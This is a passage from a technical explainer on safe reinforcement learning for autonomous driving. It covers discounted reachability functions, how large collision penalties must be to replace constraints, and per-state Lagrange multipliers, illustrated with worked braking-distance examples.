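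Despite this, the discounted form is common. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* derives its theory from the undiscounted recursion, but Yu and colleagues train the safety function with the discounted one to ensure that it converges. They tested it on a point mass with limited acceleration that had to stay within fixed bounds on position and speed. The learned feasible region closely matched the exact one, which is known for this task. Jiang and colleagues use a discounted recursion for emergency collision avoidance and obtain the exact equation only in the limit as γ approaches 1. An emergency manoeuvre lasts a few seconds, so the error may be smaller there than in a task where the consequences take a minute to appear. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists the need for a discounted formulation among the limitations of learning these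 functions.

### When the sign is right but the number is too small

The constraint decay function that Yang and colleagues describe, $\gamma^N$ for a first violation $N$ steps away, does not have this error. But when $N$ is large, a neural network has to distinguish a very small positive number from zero, which is difficult.

Suppose a policy lets the car drift at 1 cm/s toward the edge of the road, which is 1 m away. The violation is 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps, away. At $\gamma=0.99$ the function is about 0.00004. A network with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish this policy from a safe one, nor any other policy whose violation is more than 458 steps away. At $\gamma=0.9$ the limit is 43 steps, just over four seconds.

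Whether this matters depends on what the function is for. If it is used to find states from which no policy can avoid a crash, it only has to detect violations that are already unavoidable. In the braking task, a car that cannot stop from 30 m/s violates the constraint within 30 steps. The function in such a state is therefore at least 0.74 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is easy to tell from zero, but it can be as low as 0.04 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the function were used to certify that a particular policy is safe for ever, as with the drifting car, it would also have to detect violations that are minutes away.

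A higher $\gamma$ gives distant violations more weight but makes the function change more sharply at the boundary between safe and unsafe states. With $\gamma=0.999$ and the car moving at 30 m/s, the function jumps from zero in the last state where the car can stop to at least 0.97 in the first state where it can't. A neural network tends to smooth out such a jump, so it may misjudge states close to the boundary.

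### Raising γ or using more than one

One common remedy is to start training with a low γ, which makes learning fast and stable, and raise it later. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted recursion with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 as its main baseline. In the example where $h$ changes from −1 to +1, this increase means that a violation gives a positive value up to 68 steps ahead instead of 6. For a violation 300 steps ahead to give a positive value, γ would have to be above 0.9977.

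The reward and the safety function can also have different discount factors. Yu and colleagues write both with the same γ, but their program trains separate networks for return and safety, so a designer could use 0.99 for return and 0.999 for safety. The designer could then choose the reward's factor based on a preference about when to brake and set the safety factor as close to 1 as training allows, although the safety function would still take longer to learn.

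Chen and colleagues use separate parameters for two effects that γ has in the safety recursion. In Fisac and colleagues' version, a γ below 1 makes training stable, while a γ close to 1 makes the result accurate. A one-step recursion is also slow, since each update carries information about a violation back by only one step. Chen and colleagues' method instead draws a random number of steps $n$ and takes the largest $h$ recorded over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$ it also includes the network's estimate at the end. A parameter λ sets the average $n$ to $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 steps at $\lambda=0.99$. Training is stable for any δ below 1, and the result approaches the true worst violation as λ approaches 1.

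On simulated and physical humanoid robots, this method identified the boundary of the safe states and estimated safety margins better than one-step methods did. It reduces the error at any fixed setting but does not remove it. In the same example, with $\lambda=0.99$ and no cap on $n$, it gives a negative value when the violation is more than 89 steps away for $\delta=0.95$, or more than 166 steps away for $\delta=0.99$. The discounted recursion at $\gamma=0.99$ gives a negative value when the violation is more than 68 steps away.

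### Leaving the discount out

Some tasks need no discounting. In the braking task, the penalties end when the car stops, so the undiscounted total is finite for every policy that stops. Yang and colleagues therefore allow $\gamma=1$. A car that drives forever and keeps earning rewards has an infinite undiscounted total, and the usual alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step.

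The average over an infinite number of steps is unaffected by anything that happens only once. A gentle stop and a violent one both have a finite total penalty, so both average to zero, and all policies that stop the car are equally good by this measure. The average becomes useful when events repeat, for example if the car makes the same stop at every junction on an endless route.

For the safety function, a program can avoid discounting by taking the largest $h$ over a complete recorded trajectory. This requires no recursion, so discounting isn't needed for stability. Chen and colleagues train one of their comparison methods on such values and regard it as an ideal for well-controlled tests, not a practical method. The recording has to run until the outcome is settled, because the program would label a dangerous state as safe if the recording stopped before a violation. Three seconds are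 enough for a full stop from 30 m/s, but ordinary traffic has no natural end.

A recursion without γ also works if the correct values are already known for some states. In the braking task, a stationary car can stay where it is, so its value is $F^*=-d$. With those values fixed, the undiscounted recursion reaches the correct value for a car at 30 m/s after at most 30 updates, because full braking stops the car by then. On a real road, a stationary car can still be hit, so it is harder to find states that are certain to be safe.

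### Discounting without changing the sign

Newer methods put the discount inside the maximum, so that it affects the size of a violation but not its sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, develop such a function for reaching a target and note that the same argument covers avoiding an unsafe region. In the notation used here, the version for avoidance is

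$$F(s)=\max_t\,\gamma^t h(s_t),\qquad F(s)=\max\{h(s),\gamma F(s')\}.$$

Multiplying $h$ by a positive number cannot turn a violation into a safe state, and the recursion is still a contraction because γ multiplies $F(s')$. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their recursion has exactly one solution, which matches the function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The two functions' boundaries also agreed in their numerical tests.

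In the braking task, a car 20.5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s overshoots by 0.5 m even with full braking. At $\gamma=0.99$, the earlier discounted recursion gives −0.97, which wrongly indicates that the car is safe. The new recursion correctly indicates that it is unsafe, giving +0.41, which is the 0.5 m overshoot discounted over 20 steps.

The exact function now has the correct sign, but it loses the safety margin. If a car stops 10 m short of the obstacle and stays there, $\gamma^t h$ rises from −10 towards zero. Over an infinite future, the function is therefore zero whether the car stops 10 m or 10 cm short. Distant violations also shrink towards zero, as they do with $\gamma^N$. A small positive error in the learned network could therefore make a safe state look unsafe, and a cut-off that allows for this error would miss distant violations.

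Another approach is to check whether the car can reach a state known to be safe, such as a standstill with room to spare, without a violation on the way. Discounting makes this check more cautious, because an imagined drive that ends before the car reaches the target counts as a failure. In the avoidance problem, by contrast, a drive that ends before the crash counts as a success. Hsu and colleagues prove that, whatever γ is, the set of states their discounted function accepts never includes one from which the car would fail, and that this set grows towards the true one as γ rises. They note that the earlier recursion for avoidance alone has no such guarantee.

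The price is that the function rejects some states from which the car would succeed. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition on γ that prevents this in a related method. Let $T$ be the longest possible episode, $G$ the largest value of the target function, which is positive outside the target, and $\epsilon$ a margin by which it is negative everywhere inside. A reachable target is sure to be recognised if

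$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}>\frac{G}{\epsilon}.$$

With $G=\epsilon$, this becomes $\gamma^T>\tfrac12$. For an episode of 300 steps, γ must be above 0.9977, as in the avoidance example. If $G$ is ten times $\epsilon$, γ must be above about 0.9997.

Hsu and colleagues prove their guarantee for the exact function. Their learned versions wrongly accepted some states, with a false-success rate of 20% in a simulated lunar landing and 7 to 8% for a simple model of a car. For the car, they then simulated the learned policy forward from each state before accepting it. This check removed the false successes, but it relies on an accurate simulator.

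Discounting can preserve the exact set of successful states here too. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) defines a discounted function whose sign correctly identifies these states for every γ between 0 and 1, and *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves the same property for a related function. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler score. A car that arrives safely after $k$ steps receives $\beta^k$, where β is another discount factor, and a car that never arrives safely receives zero. A learned version of this score again needs a cut-off above zero, but this cut-off excludes slow successes instead of missing distant violations. With $\beta=0.99$ and a cut-off of 0.5, it would reject any stop that takes more than 68 steps, while full braking from 30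 m/s takes only 30 steps.

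## When can a penalty in the reward replace the constraint?

In the braking task, a designer can replace the constraint with a penalty subtracted from the reward when the car passes the obstacle. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy stays the same. From 20 m away at 10 m/s, with γ = 0.99, the best safe policy has a return of about −198. A coasting car passes the obstacle at step 21, so a one-off penalty of $P$ gives it a return of $-0.99^{21}P$, or about $-0.81P$. Stopping has the higher return only when $P$ is above about 245, so with a penalty of 100 the best policy is still to crash.

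The size of the penalty needed depends on the starting state. At 30 m/s with 46.5 m left, the car must brake fully for three seconds, which gives a return of −2,603. The penalty has to be a little over 3,000 to make braking worthwhile. With a penalty of 500, the best policy would stop from the first starting state and crash from the second.

### Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

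Adding terms to a reward to steer learning is called reward shaping. Penalties are one kind, and they work by changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described another kind in 1999, which cannot change the best policy. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over $N$ steps these additions sum to

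$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\right]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. If $\Phi$ is bounded and γ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the car's starting state. The returns of all policies from that state therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

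For the same reason, such terms cannot make a policy safer. Suppose a designer sets $\Phi$ to −100 in every infeasible state and 0 elsewhere, to deter the car from passing the point of no return. At γ = 0.99, a car that coasts past that point receives $0.99\times(-100)-0=-99$. At every later step it receives $-99+100=+1$. Discounted back to the moment of crossing, these later rewards add up to 99 and exactly cancel the penalty, so coasting still has a return of zero, the highest possible.

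The cancellation fails if the episode ends at the crash while $\Phi$ is still −100, because the agent never receives the later rewards that would have offset the penalty. The remaining term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ then acts as an ordinary penalty.

Potential-based terms can speed up learning. If $\Phi$ rises as the car nears its destination, the car gets feedback at every step instead of only on arrival. It also gains nothing overall by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues describe circling as a common result of badly designed progress rewards, which the car can collect repeatedly on the same stretch of road.

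A review of 19 publications on driving identified 13 that confidently could be said to use some form of shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, for overtaking and for not changing lanes. The review examined ten publications in detail, including eight of these 13. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the terms changed the best policy. Such terms can work against safety, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

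### How large must the penalty be?

A penalty on unsafe states can reproduce the constraint exactly under some conditions. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient size for it. They replace the reward with $-C$ at every step from the first violation onwards, for ever. Rewards elsewhere lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the dynamics are deterministic. The main assumption is that a violation follows within $H$ steps once an action has made it unavoidable. The argument compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one:

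- After an unsafe action, the car collects at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. Its return is at most $\dfrac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$.
- After a safe action, the car can stay safe for ever and collect at least $r_{\min}$ at each step. Its return under the best policy is at least $\dfrac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$.

Every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if the first quantity is below the second, which rearranges to

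$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

The table gives this threshold for rewards between 0 and 1, with steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Longest delay before the violation | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (1 s) | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 30 steps (3 s) | 22.6 | 0.35 | 0.030 |
| 100 steps (10 s) | about 37,600 | 1.7 | 0.11 |

The penalty has to be larger when the violation comes later, because discounting multiplies a penalty $H$ steps after the decision by $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash after ten seconds of collecting rewards hardly affects a policy's return.

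Many driving simulations end the episode at a collision and apply a single penalty. To have the same effect as a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on, that penalty must be $C/(1-\gamma)$, so 0.35 per step at γ = 0.99 becomes 35. Ending the episode also makes the result depend on whether ordinary rewards are positive or negative. With rewards between −1 and 0, the same formula gives a single penalty of 135, because crashing lets the car avoid all future negative rewards. With positive rewards, crashing is already discouraged because the car loses its future rewards. Thomas and colleagues therefore removed a constant bonus for staying upright from the task reward of their simulated walking robots, so that it would not contain a hidden safety term.

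The formula is conservative. In the braking task, with speeds up to 30 m/s, rewards between −100 and 0 and an $H$ of 30, it gives a penalty of 135 per step, or about 13,500 as a one-off. A one-off penalty of a little over 3,000 is enough for the hard stop described above.

### Why a finite penalty can be exact

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest theoretical case for penalties. It proves that, with any penalty above a finite threshold, every optimal policy for the penalised reward is also optimal for the constrained problem. Such a policy avoids failure from every feasible state and has the highest return of all policies that do so.

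In this setting, a huge penalty doesn't make the policy overly cautious. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether the penalty is 1,000 or a billion. Raising the penalty only lowers the returns of policies that fail. Once all of those returns are below the best safe policy's, raising the penalty further doesn't change which policy is optimal.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

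- The dynamics are deterministic and the rewards are bounded.
- From every infeasible state, failure comes within some fixed time, whatever the policy does.
- The trip starts in a feasible state.
- The policy is exactly optimal for the penalised reward.

Their formula for the threshold closely resembles the one above. For rewards between 0 and 1, a worst feasible return of 0, a delay of 30 steps and γ = 0.99, it gives a one-off penalty of about 38, compared with 35 from the formula above.

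The second assumption holds in the braking task, where a car that cannot stop from 30 m/s passes the obstacle within about three seconds. It fails for a ball placed near the top of a smooth hill, because the time the ball takes to roll off grows without limit as its starting point gets closer to the top. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that many standard continuous-time models have this property, but argue that the near-endless delays these models predict rarely occur in reality.

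### What makes the required penalty larger

Massiani and colleagues use a robot on a shelf to show how discounting affects the penalty needed. At the edge, the robot can either cross the shelf, which takes five seconds at a reward of −1 per second, or fall off, which earns +1 per second for one second and then breaks it. They measure discounting by a time constant $\tau$, the time it takes a reward's weight to fall to 37%. By their formula, the penalty for breaking must exceed 59 at $\tau=0.2$ seconds, because the robot's horizon is much shorter than the fall. The threshold drops to 4.4 at $\tau=1$, but rises to 5.4 at $\tau=10$ because the five seconds of negative reward on the shelf carry more weight, so raising γ, which lengthens $\tau$, does not always reduce the penalty needed.

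The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simplified satellite simulation with γ = 0.6, the satellite had to hold a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the exact target state, any penalty above zero was enough. Massiani and colleagues then gave the satellite a reward of 1 per step for being near the right height at any speed, including speeds from which it could no longer avoid failure. The required penalty rose to 111. When they instead penalised high speeds and use of the thruster, it was 136. Designers add rewards like these to make learning easier, but each addition can make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

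The penalty can be smaller if it starts sooner. If it starts when the car enters an infeasible state, one step after the unsafe action, the threshold at γ = 0.99 falls from 0.35 per step to 0.01. The designer must then know where the feasible region ends, which can be determined from the feasibility functions described earlier.

A penalty can also grow with the size of the violation. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses such penalties because exact constraints would make its optimisation too complex. The penalty is a weight $p$ times the amount by which the state breaks its limits. That amount is the largest violation when several limits apply together, and the smallest when satisfying any one set of limits is enough. The paper tests the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control and other tasks.

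Whether such a penalty can enforce the constraint exactly depends on its shape. In the braking task from 20 m at 10 m/s, an extra metre of stopping distance raises the best policy's return by about 12 units. A penalty proportional to the overshoot makes the car stop in time if its weight is above roughly 0.2 per metre per step. A penalty proportional to the square of the overshoot always leaves some overshoot, because the square of a very small overshoot is negligible. With a weight of 1, the best policy stops about 10 cm too late, and a tenfold increase in the weight reduces this to about 1 cm. Such an overshoot matters little at a lane marking, but for a pedestrian the designer would have to set the limit further away by a safety margin.

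### Penalties in training

In driving, $H$ and the range of rewards are rarely known in advance. Thomas and colleagues used their formula in a learning algorithm that calculates $C$ from the rewards observed so far. The algorithm also learns a model of the dynamics and simulates ten steps ahead, so it can penalise many crashes without causing them. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to run forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. The algorithm matched or exceeded the return of several safe learning methods, with far fewer violations.

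That comparison mixes the advantage of the penalty with that of a learned model, which the competing methods lacked. A better test of the penalty is the same algorithm with $C=0$, which learned about as quickly but had more violations. *ROSARL* (2023) similarly estimates a penalty during training, using the lowest and highest rewards and values encountered so far. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark on the simulated robots of Safety Gym in which penalty methods did better than constrained policy optimization, an algorithm made for constraints.

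Thomas and colleagues found that a larger $C$ led to fewer violations but slower learning. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best policy, not how long a program takes to find it. A program that incurs a very large penalty early may avoid whole areas of the state space and never find the good policies that pass through them.

The theorem requires values to drop sharply at the edge of the feasible region, while values inside it stay unaffected. Neural networks smooth out such drops, so a very large penalty also lowers the estimated value of safe states near the edge. Massiani and colleagues regard it as an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for neural network policies.

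### Policies that act at random on purpose

Many current algorithms, including the well-known soft actor-critic algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built on, add an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions, so the bonus rewards a policy for being unpredictable. This helps the program explore during training.

With this bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constraint exactly, because the best policy takes every action with a nonzero probability. That probability is proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value, including future bonuses, and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose there are two actions and the unsafe one's value is 10 lower. At $\alpha=1$, the policy takes the unsafe action with a probability of about 0.0045% per step. A car that spends a minute, or 600 steps,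 in such states has a 2.7% chance of taking it at least once. At $\alpha=2$, with the same difference in value, that chance is 98%.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee for this case, again with deterministic dynamics. For any small probability δ, a large enough penalty makes the best policy δ-safe, meaning that it gives no unsafe action a probability above δ in any feasible state. As the example shows, δ applies to a single action at a single step, so the risk over a whole trip can be much higher.

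They also prove that when the penalty exceeds some finite value, the most probable action in every feasible state is safe. A developer can therefore follow the common practice of training with random actions and then deploying a policy that always takes the most probable one.

Unexpectedly, the bonus keeps the policy away from the edge of the feasible region. Few actions are safe there, so a policy that avoids the unsafe ones has little freedom and collects less of the bonus. To test whether this made policies more robust, Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot without disturbances, then added random errors to their actions in 100 test runs per setting. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood larger errors but performed worse at their tasks. The hopper moved more slowly, and in some cases it learned to stand still.

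### Accidents that happen by chance

An unsafe action always leads to a violation in a deterministic world, but a slightly risky action in traffic usually doesn't. Suppose an action gains 1 unit of reward and leads to a crash with probability $p$. Ignoring discounting, the policy should avoid it only if the penalty is above $1/p$. The penalty must therefore exceed 1,000 for a one-in-a-thousand risk and a billion for a one-in-a-billion risk. If the risks can be arbitrarily small, no single penalty is large enough for all of them.

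Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics in which an action counts as unsafe if it leaves a crash probability of at least $p$, even with the best driving afterwards. They assume that the crash comes within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. Their condition on the penalty requires $q\gamma^H$ to be greater than $p$. But they note that $q$ cannot be greater than $p$, and $\gamma^H$ is below 1, so the condition is impossible to meet. More fundamentally, a penalty cannot enforce a sharp limit of 1% on risk, because it makes an action with a 1.01% risk only slightly worse than one with a 0.99% risk, and a modest gain in reward can outweigh the difference.

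Very large penalties also make learning harder because they increase the variance of the return, which measures how much it differs from trip to trip. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider trips whose return is normally between −1 and 1, but is $-r$ in an accident, which happens with probability $p$. For accidents to substantially affect the average return, $pr$ must be well above 1, so $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$. The variance is then roughly $pr^2$, which is also much larger than $1/p$.

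With one accident per million trips and a penalty of 10 million, accidents reduce the average return by 10, and the variance of the return is about 100 million. If a program learns from batches of 10,000 trips, 99% of the batches contain no accident, and in those the penalty does nothing to make it drive more carefully. When a batch includes an accident, the penalty lowers the batch's average return by 1,000. Estimating the average return to within about 1 unit would take 100 million trips.

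Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a program should not learn safety from such rewards. They divide the driving software into a learned part, which proposes what the car should do, and a planner, which is not trained and enforces fixed safety constraints. The learned part is then trained only on ordinary rewards.

This calculation is a strong argument against learning from rare crashes, but it does not favour constraints over penalties in general, because a constraint on an expected cost estimated from sampled trips has the same problem. The constraint $h(s)\le0$ has an advantage because it uses extra information, contained in $h$ and the dynamics. In the braking task, one can tell from the distance and speed that a crash has become unavoidable before it happens. A designer could use the same information to penalise near misses, which are far more common than crashes, or could start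 simulated trips in dangerous situations so that crashes are no longer rare.

### Why no fixed penalty can reproduce a budget

A limit on expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, is harder to replace with a penalty than a ban on all violations is. In the earlier braking example with a budget of one crash per hundred trips, coasting had a return of 0 and steady braking had a return of −213. The best policy coasted on a random 1% of trips and braked steadily on the rest, for an average return of −210.9.

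Suppose a penalty of $P$ per crash, undiscounted for simplicity, replaces the budget. The optimal policy always coasts if $P$ is below 213 and always brakes if $P$ is above 213. At exactly 213, a crash and a stop score the same, so the policy that the budget selects, coasting on 1% of trips, is optimal, but so is coasting on none or all of them. No value of $P$ makes the budget's policy the only optimal one.

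This is consistent with strong duality (also called a zero duality gap), a well-known result for constrained Markov decision processes. Under strong duality, the constrained and penalised problems have the same optimal value if the penalty is right. With $P=213$ and a credit of $0.01P$ for the permitted crashes, every policy scores $-213+2.13$, or −210.9, which is the best return within the budget. The optimal values therefore match, but this doesn't identify which of the tied policies stays within the budget.

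In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example. The best policy within the budget takes the risky action with 10% probability. This policy maximises the penalised reward only if the penalty is exactly 10, and at that penalty every probability from 0 to 100% is equally good. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor way to solve problems that allow some risk.

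The example also bears on the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single reward can express any goal. A Markov decision process with one reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. Here, every policy that solves the problem randomises, so no reward on the same states and actions has exactly those policies as its optimum. In practice, training methods that search for the right penalty by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier can also swing between too much caution and too little.

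With a budget of zero, the penalty no longer has to equal one exact value, because any value above the threshold works. The strictest constraint is therefore the easiest to replace with a penalty, provided that some policy can satisfy it with certainty. If no policy can, every policy has some chance of incurring the penalty, and the size of the penalty again determines how much risk the best policy takes. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure would then make policies worse at the original task, and recommend limits on risk for such cases.

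### The penalties that researchers have chosen

In the audit described at the start, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a policy could crash under published rewards and still score as well as a parked car. Most papers did not fully describe their rewards, so the team wrote to the researchers for missing details. They then solved for the success probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked have equal returns:

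$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

In their worked example, a success has a return of 10, a crash −10 and staying parked −5. Solving the equation gives $p=0.25$, so driving scores as well as staying parked when three out of four trips end in a crash. For a 1 km route, that is one collision every 0.83 km. They converted the result for each reward function into kilometres per collision in this way and compared it with figures for human drivers.

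The reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing intersections is one of the two that gave a parked car a higher return than a crash. It gives +1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit has a return of −1. If a crossing takes 5 seconds, a success has a return of 0.75 and a crash halfway through has a return of about −10.1. Driving then has a higher expected return than waiting as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a collision.

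Other rewards gave collisions even less weight. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) gave a car a reward of 1 for each step at 80 km/h and a penalty of 10 for a collision, so ten steps at that speed offset the penalty for a collision. They used γ = 0.99 and ended the episode at the collision. The formula of Thomas and colleagues gives a penalty of 35 if we count only the speed reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, and assume that crashes can take 30 steps to develop.

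Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenage driver crashes. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies the crash rate of US drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37 to account for alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

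The audit compares a crash with staying parked, not with arriving safely, which normally scores higher than either. A policy that can avoid every crash may therefore still do so under these rewards. The audit shows how much risk the rewards allow when a policy cannot avoid every crash. It also computes returns without discounting, as is usual for trips with an end, although nearly all the projects discounted rewards in training. It covers research published up to 2020, so it provides little evidence about rewards designed since then.

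There is also a practical argument for low collision penalties. At the start of training, a policy crashes on most trips. With a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn that staying still is better than driving so badly, and then never move again. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as driving improves.

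All eight teams that reported how they chose their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the weights until the policy drove acceptably. Weights found this way depend on the learning algorithm, the training time and the test situations, and may not work if any of these change.

As an alternative, Knox and colleagues propose expressing every consequence of a trip in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for risks to life, and in 2020 it valued preventing one death at \$11.6 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of a death costs \$11.60, which a designer could compare with the value of a passenger's time or the price of fuel. Such a penalty lets a policy take a risk when the benefit is worth more than the expected harm, so it is not a substitute for $h(s)\le0$. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving project that had used such a reward, and they note that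 some consequences, such as legal penalties and passengers' fear, are hard to convert into a common unit.

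## How is a policy trained to satisfy a constraint in every state?

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to get its size right before training starts. Most constrained methods instead adjust the weight on the constraint during training. This weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, plays the part of the penalty. For a limit $C_{\max}$ on expected cost, the program repeats three steps:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates the return $J$ and the expected cost $C$.
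2. It changes the policy slightly to raise $J-\lambda C$.
3. It updates the multiplier to $\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha(C-C_{\max})\}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

If the multiplier settles at a positive value, the cost equals the limit.

### One multiplier averages over states

The braking task shows the problem with using a single multiplier for every state. Without discounting and in continuous time, the gentlest stop from 10 m/s within $D$ metres has a return of about $-4{,}444/D$. Suppose half of all trips start 10 m from the obstacle and half start 30 m away. The program requires the average of $F$, the worst future violation, to be at most zero. For a car that starts $d_0$ metres from the obstacle and stops after $D$ metres, $F=D-d_0$.

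The policy then maximises $-4{,}444/D-\lambda(D-d_0)$. The starting distance $d_0$ only adds a constant, so the best $D$ is the same for both cars. At $\lambda=11.1$, both stop after 20 m, one 10 m past the obstacle and the other 10 m short. The average violation is zero, so the multiplier stops changing, although half of all trips end in a crash. A violation measure that is never negative would prevent this cancellation, but if the allowed average is above zero, a policy can still concentrate the violations in the hardest states.

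Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained a braking policy with a safety constraint that had to hold only on average over starting states. The car could brake at up to 5 m/s², and every training run started from a feasible state. They then tested the policy from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The region from which the car stopped in time poorly matched the true feasible region.

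The same pattern appeared in a simulated robot task with a single-multiplier method. The estimated costs of individual states were spread almost symmetrically around the limit, so the average met the limit but about half of the states exceeded it.

### A multiplier for each state

Ma and colleagues give each state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$. In the example above, the multiplier is 44 for the car at 10 m and 4.9 for the car at 30 m, and both cars stop exactly at the obstacle. Avoiding the crashes lowers the average return from −222 to −296.

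A continuous state space has infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs its multiplier, $\lambda(s)$. The program trains this network alongside the policy and the critics, the networks that estimate future reward and cost. At each sampled state, the update raises $\lambda(s)$ if the estimated cost from that state is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under.

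In an infeasible state, the cost is over the limit under every policy, so every update raises the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ and it grows without bound. Ma and colleagues use this to identify infeasible states. They take a multiplier of zero to mean that the constraint is not restricting the policy, a moderate value to mean that it is, and a value above a cut-off to mean that no policy can satisfy it. For their robot tasks, they estimated a cut-off of 2 from the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients.

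The correct multipliers for the braking task can be worked out from the same continuous-time formulas, with braking limited to 10 m/s².

| Distance at 10 m/s | Correct $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.2 |
| 20 m | 11 |
| 10 m | 44 |
| 5.5 m | 183 |
| 5.01 m | about 1,300 |
| Below 5 m | Grows without bound |

Because the multiplier $\lambda$ rises without limit as the distance falls towards 5 m, any finite cut-off also labels some feasible states as infeasible. The multiplier can be positive even when danger is not close. A car 60 m away has plenty of room, but its multiplier is positive because the reward would be higher if the car never braked.

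The method limits the expected discounted cost from each starting state. This is weaker than requiring $h\le0$ at every step, unless the limit is zero. In two obstacle-avoidance tasks, Ma and colleagues allowed 10% of steps to be dangerous. Their policies exceeded that rate in 3 of 100 test runs on the first task and 8 of 100 on the second. Policies from three methods that limit the average cost exceeded it in 52 to 73 runs on the first task and 47 to 77 on the second. Ma and colleagues' policies also collected less reward than those from all three methods on both tasks.

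That loss of reward is to be expected. Ma and colleagues prove that, if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the state-wise limits also meets the average limit, so the best return under the state-wise limits can't be higher than under the average limit. They also present a theorem that it is at least as high, which in that case can hold only if the two returns are equal. The proof of this latter theorem contains an error. It minimises a jointly convex function over policies and takes the result to be concave, when it is convex.

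### Why the multiplier oscillates

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method has oscillations. To reduce them, they update the multiplier network less often than the policy and start training it only once the estimated cost is close to the limit.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) attributes the problem to the multiplier's gradual response to violations. The multiplier is still too low after the policy has become unsafe, then keeps rising until it is too high and the policy becomes overcautious.

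Using a network to represent $\lambda$ makes this worse in two ways. Raising $\lambda$ at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby, because the same weights produce both values. And as the policy changes, the car visits different states, so training can overwrite correct values for dangerous states the car no longer visits.

Their method adds a penalty on the square of the violation. With $\rho$ for the weight of this penalty, each round has four steps:

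1. The policy is updated to minimise $-J+\frac{1}{2\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}^2\right]$.
2. For each sampled state, the program computes a target, $\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}$.
3. It trains the multiplier network to match these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning.
4. If the overall violation is above $1/\rho$, it raises $\rho$ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

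The squared penalty acts as soon as a violation appears, before the multiplier $\lambda$ has risen. On its own it would always leave some overshoot, as in the earlier braking example, but $\lambda$ keeps rising until the overshoot is gone.

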